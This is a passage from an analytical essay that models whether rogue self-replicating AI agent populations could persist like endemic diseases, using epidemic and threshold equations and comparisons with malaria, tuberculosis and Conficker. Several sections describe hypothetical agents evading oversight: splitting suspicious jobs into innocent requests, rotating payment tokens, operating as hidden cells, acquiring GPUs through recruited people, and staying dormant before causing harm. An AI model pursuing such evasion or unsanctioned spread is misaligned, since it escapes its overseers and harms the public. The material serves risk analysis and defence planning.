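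There is a little evidence that groups of AI agents can follow this kind of curve. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated an evacuation and fitted an SIS model to the share of alarmed agents, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Individual runs gave poor estimates of the spread and recovery rates, but the ratio of the two was fairly consistent, and the equilibrium level depends only on that ratio. However, the simulation lasted only three minutes, and alarm spreading among agents is very different from a rogue population.

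The assumption that each agent has a fixed number of contacts is harder to defend. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that on a forum where every agent reads every post, each agent's contacts grow with the population. It calculates that even the most resistant AI model it considered could sustain an outbreak there if the forum had more than ten agents. The rate of spread would then depend on population size, which the model of Zhang and colleagues does not allow for.

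### A threshold instead of a level

The model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lets the number of agents itself grow or shrink. The population gains agents when existing members install new agents on computers they have broken into, steal the credentials to run new agents, or recruit agents already running. It loses agents when defenders shut them down or their computing budgets run out.

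Suppose first that every agent works alone. In each interval it makes one attempt to add agents, which succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average. A fraction μ of existing agents disappears in the same interval. If time is measured in these intervals, then:

change in N = N(κq − μ)

Whatever its size, the population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. It can hold steady only if q is exactly μ/κ, and even a slight change in q would make it grow or shrink.

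Now suppose that the agents cooperate on one joint attempt. Its chance of success, p(N), depends on how many agents there are, and a success adds κ agents for each existing one:

change in N = N(κp(N) − μ)

Gains equal losses only where p(N) = μ/κ. To find that population, Crawley and Tanaka need to know how quickly p(N) rises. They treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They also assume that each increase in depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that would still fail. If the agents divide the search between them without repeating each other's work, the chance of failure is:

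1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−a)

Here p₀ is the chance of success for a tested group of N₀ agents. The exponent a, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, describes how much extra agents help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

critical N = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/a)

In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. Doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. But failure only has to fall from 90% to 80%, which takes slightly fewer than five doublings. The critical population is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

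If 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead, the critical population drops to about 90. That variation is not in the paper, and neither are the figures below, which assume that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. (Crawley and Tanaka specify only their ratio, which is all the threshold depends on.)

| Agents | Average losses per interval | Average gains if 16 agents succeed 10% of the time | Average gains if 16 agents succeed 15% of the time |
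|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 22.2 |
| 463 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 56.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 110.6 | 132.3 |

A population of 200 shrinks in the first case and grows in the second. Defenders who saw it slowly dying out would have good reason to leave it alone, but a modest improvement in the agents would make that decision wrong.

Weaker defences also lower the threshold. If 16 agents still succeed 10% of the time but defenders remove 7.5% of agents per interval instead of 10%, the threshold falls from 463 to about 82. If they remove 12.5%, it rises to about 2,900.

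The threshold is an equilibrium because gains equal losses there, but it is unstable. A population slightly below it keeps shrinking, and one slightly above it keeps growing. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *The spread of non‐native species* explains that a new population below such a threshold may die out even where conditions are otherwise favourable.

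Smith and colleagues' malaria model also had an unstable level, but infections above it settled at a stable endemic level. In Crawley and Tanaka's basic model, a population above the threshold grows without limit.

A population at the threshold would probably still fluctuate, because the equation describes averages. With the values in the table, a successful attempt adds half as many agents as already exist. From 463 agents, the population would fall to about 417 in four intervals out of five and rise to about 648 in the other. Smaller values of κ and μ in the same ratio would make these changes smaller.

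A small population could still persist if people kept releasing new agents. Suppose they release two per interval and 16 agents succeed 10% of the time. The average population then settles at about 77, where new arrivals make up for losses. If people release three per interval instead, losses never offset the arrivals, and the population passes the threshold and keeps growing. This calculation also goes beyond the paper. The population of 77 would be stable but not endemic, because it depends on new agents arriving from outside, much as malaria cases in Britain depend on travellers.

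### Versions of the second model with a ceiling

Crawley and Tanaka also consider what happens if cooperation becomes less effective in large groups. In one version, the agents' combined work levels off because they share something with limited capacity, such as a communication channel. In their example, the threshold rises to about 550, but populations above it still grow without limit. If cooperation helps too little, there is no threshold and every population shrinks.

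Another version does have an upper limit, because coordinating a large group takes so much effort that each extra agent reduces the group's total useful work. With the most effective group size set at 1,500, populations below about 761 shrink, those between 761 and 2,610 grow, and those above 2,610 shrink, so 2,610 is a stable equilibrium. *Allee Effect and Oncolytic Virotherapy* models tumours with a standard equation that has the same two features, a minimum number of cells needed for growth and a maximum that the surroundings can support.

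This ceiling exists only if the agents cannot avoid interfering with each other. Crawley and Tanaka point out that the agents could prevent the decline by leaving some of their number idle or splitting into independent groups.

Even where the ceiling holds, its level depends on the agents' capabilities. If 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, the same equations put the lower threshold at about 95 and the stable level at about 6,400. As in the first model, the equilibrium remains stable, but its level changes greatly.

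A shortage of computers could also limit growth by reducing κ, and a larger population might attract more attention from defenders, which would raise μ. The second possibility resembles Ngo's argument that rogue agents become easier to find as they do more. Crawley and Tanaka mention both but do not work out how large the population would then be.

### What the models keep fixed

Each model reaches its result by holding several things constant that could change in a real population:

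| | Zhang and colleagues | Crawley and Tanaka, basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The same success rate at every contact | Groups do better as they grow, but individual agents do not improve |
| Defence | A fixed share of infected agents cleaned per cycle | A fixed share of agents lost per interval |
| Resources | 40,000 agents that could be infected | Computers and credentials never run short |
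| Mix of agents | All alike, with the same number of contacts | Different kinds allowed, in fixed proportions |
| Result | One stable level | A threshold, with no stable level above it |

The results differ largely because the two models treat resources differently. Zhang and colleagues get a stable level because infected agents run out of others to infect. Crawley and Tanaka include no such limit, and they add cooperation that makes larger populations more effective.

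The mix of agents could change even if no individual agent did. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out that a riskier variant that reproduces faster can become common enough to change the population's average behaviour. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a growing share of more capable agents would lower the threshold even if no one released a better AI model.

Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" and do not claim that it gives precise predictions or that any current population is near a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to enlarge agent populations gradually in controlled environments, measure how capability grows, and re-estimate the threshold for each new generation of models.

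The existing data are too thin to estimate it. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. They estimated a collaboration gain between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example with a threshold of 463, that range alone would put the threshold anywhere between about 90 and about 1,800. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the test did not measure whether agents could add members to a population. The idea that cooperation can create a threshold is much more credible than any particular number.

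Neither model includes how much harm each agent does. Zhang and colleagues count infected agents regardless of their instructions, and Crawley and Tanaka count active agents regardless of what they do. A stable population of 2,000 agents could be sending spam or attacking hospitals, and the equations would be the same.

### When behaviour spreads between unchanged models

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, modelling the spread of harmful behaviour itself. An agent working on a legitimate task occasionally comes up with a prohibited shortcut. Other agents read about it in a message or a shared file, and some adopt it and pass it on, without any change to their model weights. An agent can drop the behaviour, but this gives it no lasting immunity.

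In the simplest version, R0 is the number of other agents that one affected agent sends the plan to before it recovers, multiplied by the share that adopt it. Suppose 40% adopt it. If each affected agent reaches two others, R0 is 0.8, and an outbreak involves five agents on average, including the first. If a new message board lets each affected agent reach three others, R0 is 1.2 and the behaviour can spread through much of the population.

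Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents continue harmful behaviour they did not start. On 20 ordinary tasks, the four model versions in their main experiment took a prohibited action 0–5% of the time. The researchers then gave them the history of a similar task in which an earlier agent was about to take such an action, and told them to continue. The model versions took that action 40–95% of the time.

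This is good evidence that an agent that rarely starts harmful behaviour may still readily continue it. It is much weaker evidence for an epidemic, because a modified model produced the histories used in the experiment and nobody observed the behaviour passing along a chain of agents. Wu and colleagues say that contact and recovery rates still need to be measured, and that the share of agents taking a prohibited action is not the same as the share that would adopt a plan and spread it.

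If behaviour does spread in this way, a growing share of a tolerated population could become harmful even if the number of agents and the models they run stayed the same.

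## Whether the lessons from disease carry over to rogue AI

All five diseases persisted, but for different reasons and with different results:

| Disease | What held the level | What moved it | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Immunity from infection and vaccination | New variants, fading immunity, seasons | Risk per infection fell sharply, then levelled off |
| Malaria | Continued control, or near-constant transmission where control was weak | Lapses in control, resistance | Fell under control and rose again where control lapsed |
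| Tuberculosis | Treatment, and a reservoir of latent infection that changes slowly | Neglected programmes, HIV | In the US, fell for decades, then rose as harder-to-cure strains spread |
| Influenza | Immunity from earlier infections | Changes in the virus, and which subtype dominates | No clear trend, but large differences between winters |
| Myxomatosis | Resistance in rabbits, and the virus's dependence on living hosts | Evolution of both rabbits and virus | Fell among wild rabbits, while the virus later became deadlier to rabbits without resistance |

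Most of what kept these levels steady was either biological or the work of health services. A rogue AI population would stabilize only if something else had the same effect.

### Immunity

Infection leaves people immune, which slows an epidemic even if nobody intervenes.

A computer does not automatically become immune after a rogue agent breaks into it. Someone has to notice the break-in, work out how the agent got in, write a patch (a software update that closes the flaw) and get owners to install it. Companies can also close the agent's accounts and learn to detect its behaviour. These measures resemble vaccination more than natural immunity, because people have to keep carrying them out.

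A patch has some advantages over a vaccine. It doesn't wear off, and a company can send it to millions of computers within days. But it fixes only one flaw, so defenders need new patches whenever agents find new flaws, much as influenza vaccines need updating for new strains.

Closing accounts has the same weakness. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents paying with cryptocurrency tokens might switch to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. An agent could also hide a suspicious job from the company running the model by splitting it into several innocent-looking requests.

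Vaccinating one person usually makes the neighbours safer, but publishing a patch can endanger people who have not installed it yet, because attackers can find the flaw by looking at what changed in the code. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a similar test from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

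### Mildness

Myxoma virus became less lethal at first because it spread poorly from rabbits that died quickly. A rogue agent, by contrast, needs computers and money, and it can usually keep the money it takes from someone even after ruining them.

An agent on a hijacked computer depends on its host to some extent. If it slows the machine so much that the owner wipes the disk, it loses that copy of itself. But this gives it a reason to spare only the machine, which it could still use to defraud thousands of other people.

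Detection is a more plausible reason for rogue AIs to become milder. People have a reason to look for and remove agents that cause visible harm, so the most conspicuous agents may not last long. This would probably reduce some kinds of harm, especially crude and destructive attacks.

When defenders remove the rogue agents they notice, they favour agents whose harm is hard to see, but those agents can still do harm. An agent that steals $10,000 from one person will probably prompt a call to the bank or the police. An agent that takes $1 from each of 10,000 people does the same financial damage, but most of the victims may never notice. If defenders remove the first agent and miss the second, the surviving population will look milder than it is.

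An agent could also do nothing harmful for a long time and then start causing harm. Defenders who judged it by its past behaviour would have had little reason to remove it earlier.

### Better models without mutation

Influenza escapes immunity through mutations that arise by chance and then spread from person to person. A rogue agent built on text files can become more capable much faster by switching to a better model that someone else has made, with almost no change to its own files.

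*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that selection will make agents better at surviving and spreading, but only within the limits of the models they run on. A better model raises those limits for every agent that can use it. The existing population of rogue agents can therefore adopt the improvement and survive, whereas a successful new strain of influenza replaces the old ones.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on whether natural selection will shape advanced AI, Boudry and Friederich point out two differences from ordinary evolution: AI systems can take features from unrelated systems, and they can change in large leaps instead of small steps. They conclude that natural selection is less useful for understanding such systems. These differences also make the speed of biological evolution a poor guide to how quickly a rogue population could change.

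Switching models might not always work. The new model might refuse tasks that the old one accepted or need hardware that the agent cannot get, and nobody knows how reliably an agent's goals would carry over.

But the options available to rogue agents are unlikely to get worse, because a developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone can then copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private system.

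### How quickly the available models improve

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose weights stay private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with.

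Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus more on the public tests. Companies with closed models also do not always release their best ones.

AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a model nearly seven months older. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch put the lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

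Rogue agents can become more capable even with a lag of this kind, because open-weight models that stay six months behind the leading models improve just as fast. For example, the open-weight model Kimi's score on Epoch's index rose from 148.2 to 151.6 between January and April 2026, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This increase is about two fifths of the average gap between open and closed models, and an agent using the January version might have needed only to change a setting to get the improvement.

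How fast the leading models are improving is harder to estimate. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

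METR itself gives several reasons for caution:

- It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.
- In March 2026, METR calculated that errors in the task lengths might be inflating the horizons of the best models, and that correcting them could reduce those horizons by about 30%. It could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.
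- Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.
- METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

A time horizon also measures the difficulty of the self-contained tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can operate alone. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might still fail to earn enough to cover its server rent for a month.

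A tenfold increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's internal data that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This objection matters for rogue agents because running a scam or a business resembles messy real work more than it resembles a benchmark.

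METR's newest tests partly support Naam. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reported on models' abilities in tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful.

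The rate of improvement may be increasing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

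So nobody knows how much more capable a rogue agent would become in a year. But even at the slowest of METR's three rates, models improve quickly compared with H3N2 influenza, which moved to a new antigenic cluster about once every three years.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use better models too, and they often get them first. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and better techniques for using them.

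Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic about what this means. Software makers had long accepted that they could not remove every exploitable flaw, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for almost everyone. Mozilla now thinks "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". If defenders can find flaws faster than programmers add new ones, they could make some kinds of attack permanently harder. That would lower the level of a rogue population that depended on those attacks.

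Developers can also give defenders a head start. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI also sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

But Firefox is a favourable case, because Mozilla has a dedicated security team and can send updates to its users. Many servers belong to people who rarely update anything. A rogue population does not need to break into well-defended computers if enough badly defended ones exist, and patches cannot stop it from renting computers openly. Epoch's $1,000 attacks also came six months after Mozilla's burst of fixes, so even good defenders have a gap between writing a fix and protecting their users.

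Equal progress by attackers and defenders would not guarantee a steady population either. In the models from the previous section, a low population level requires agents to spread and disappear at nearly the same rate, so a few months' advantage for either side could change that level considerably. Other factors could also upset the balance. For example, cheaper computing would help agents cover their costs, and criminals who run ransomware or botnets (networks of hijacked computers) might compete with rogue agents or sell them access.

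### Whether rogue agents would fall behind

Ngo expected rogue agents to fall behind the leading laboratories, partly because they would lack computing power. Segerie replied in the 2024 discussion that they might not need to keep up. To him, the important question was how long a rogue agent would take to become dangerous. Another participant suggested that agents with good hacking skills could steal the laboratories' progress.

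Wijk explained how agents might get enough hardware to survive. Powerful graphics processors are scattered around the world, and agents could recruit people to buy them in shops or through fake start-ups. The agents could also operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so finding one would not expose the others. The week before, one participant had rented three servers, each with eight high-end processors, without any identity check.

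Wijk thought the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the supply of processors, and he did not claim they could get even 5% of the world's total. He also thought their position would worsen as people handled newer and better processors more carefully.

Ngo is probably right that rogue agents would remain less capable than the laboratories' best models, but their abilities could still grow. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors matched the leading models within a year. If this trend continues, an agent with modest hardware could have roughly today's best abilities by late 2027. A shortage of computing power would limit the number of agents and delay their improvement, but would not stop it.

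A pause in AI development would change this, because agents that rely on other people's models would soon have no better ones to switch to. Ngo also thought that a world able to agree on a pause could easily restrict rogue agents. Greenblatt was less confident, and guessed that a serious attempt to slow AI development might be 20% less likely to work if powerful rogue AIs were at large.

### Whether partial suppression breeds resistance

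In a 2026 comment on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a reader compared rogue agents to bacteria exposed to antibiotics. The reader thought that about the worst response would be to make copying harder until the agents' numbers fell, then stop before eliminating them, because the most resistant would survive and multiply, as with tuberculosis. The reader therefore advised against any measure that was not reasonably sure to remove every agent of the kind it targeted.

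The essayist agreed, provided that agents had already begun to evolve. If there were only a few agents and their files rarely changed, resistance might not be a problem for a while.

The warning is sound, but the advice goes too far. Malaria control has never eliminated the parasite from Africa, yet it prevents an enormous number of deaths even as resistance spreads. New York controlled its resistant tuberculosis by treating patients more thoroughly, and giving up on treatment would have let many of them die.

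The lesson from tuberculosis is to use several measures together. Suppose that 1% of a population of 100,000 agents can evade account closures, and that 1% can evade blocking by model providers. If the two abilities are independent and defenders use both measures at once, about ten agents survive. If defenders use only account closures at first, 1,000 survive. If these multiply back to 100,000 and their copies keep the ability to evade closures, 1,000 agents that can evade both measures will survive when defenders then try blocking.

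This assumes that what helps agents survive becomes more common without anyone choosing it. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development so far has been more like domestication. Breeders produced gentle dogs by deciding which ones could reproduce, and AI developers similarly decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Competition between companies therefore need not produce selfish or aggressive AI, because people can select for obedience. (Domesticated does not mean safe, as Boudry and Friederich add, since people have also bred dogs to fight.)

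Their reassurance does not extend to a rogue population. They say an animal population stops being domesticated when people lose control of its reproduction, and that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would similarly "go feral". They agree that superintelligent AIs competing in this way could be a grave danger.

Rogue agents would still be a mixed case. They would be feral, but people would have made the models they ran on, and some of the caution developers train into those models might survive. The agents might also plan their own changes instead of waiting for useful variations to appear by chance.

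### Conficker

Some malicious software has persisted for years without becoming more dangerous. Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. It infected millions of computers that lacked the patch, and later versions also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks.

Conficker's creators released their last known version of the worm in April 2009. It kept running without them, and about six years later researchers at Delft University of Technology still found nearly a million infected machines. Conficker had become endemic in the sense used here, and most people had stopped thinking about it.

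The Conficker worm did relatively little damage for its size, mainly because its creators lost much of their ability to use it. Infected computers looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. Security researchers figured out how the worm generated the list, then worked with companies and internet registries to register or block the addresses in advance. The last version briefly installed fake antivirus software and a program for sending spam, but no major attack followed.

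Conficker's code also stopped changing, so the original patch kept working and new computers were mostly safe. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation, which makes them a marginal case of natural selection. Conficker could get past the patch only if a person wrote a new version.

The Conficker worm is good evidence that self-spreading software can linger for years without becoming more harmful. It is weaker evidence that the number of infections will hold steady, because Conficker's slowly declined as people cleaned or replaced their computers. The first rogue agents might behave similarly if they were badly made and tied to one model. But an agent that can edit its own instructions and choose a new model can change without its creators, so defenders could not stop it from changing by cutting off their contact with it.

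### When a rogue population would hold a fixed level

A rogue AI population would hold a roughly fixed level only under conditions like these:

- **Growth slows as the population gets larger.** Computers or money could run short, or a larger population could be easier to find.
- **The balance between agents and defences stays the same.** Either the models available to the agents stop improving, or defences improve at the same pace and reach most computers without long delays.
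- **Defenders keep up their efforts when little seems to be happening.** The history of malaria and tuberculosis suggests that this is difficult.
- **The mix of agents stays about the same.** Agents that are better at hiding or surviving must not gradually replace the rest.
- **People do not release many more agents than before.** A surge of new releases could raise the level even if existing agents were no better at spreading.

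The growth of a rogue AI population is quite likely to be limited, since computers and money are finite. The population is much less likely to reach a constant balance with defences while AI models improve every few months. It might level off after each new model and jump when the next one appears, so a steady count for half a year would be weak evidence that it had settled permanently.

For a rogue AI population to stay mild, the number of agents, each agent's ability to do harm, and its use of that ability would all have to stay about the same. Ten thousand agents running clumsy scams could switch to a better model and start running convincing ones, and the harm would rise even though the population had not grown.
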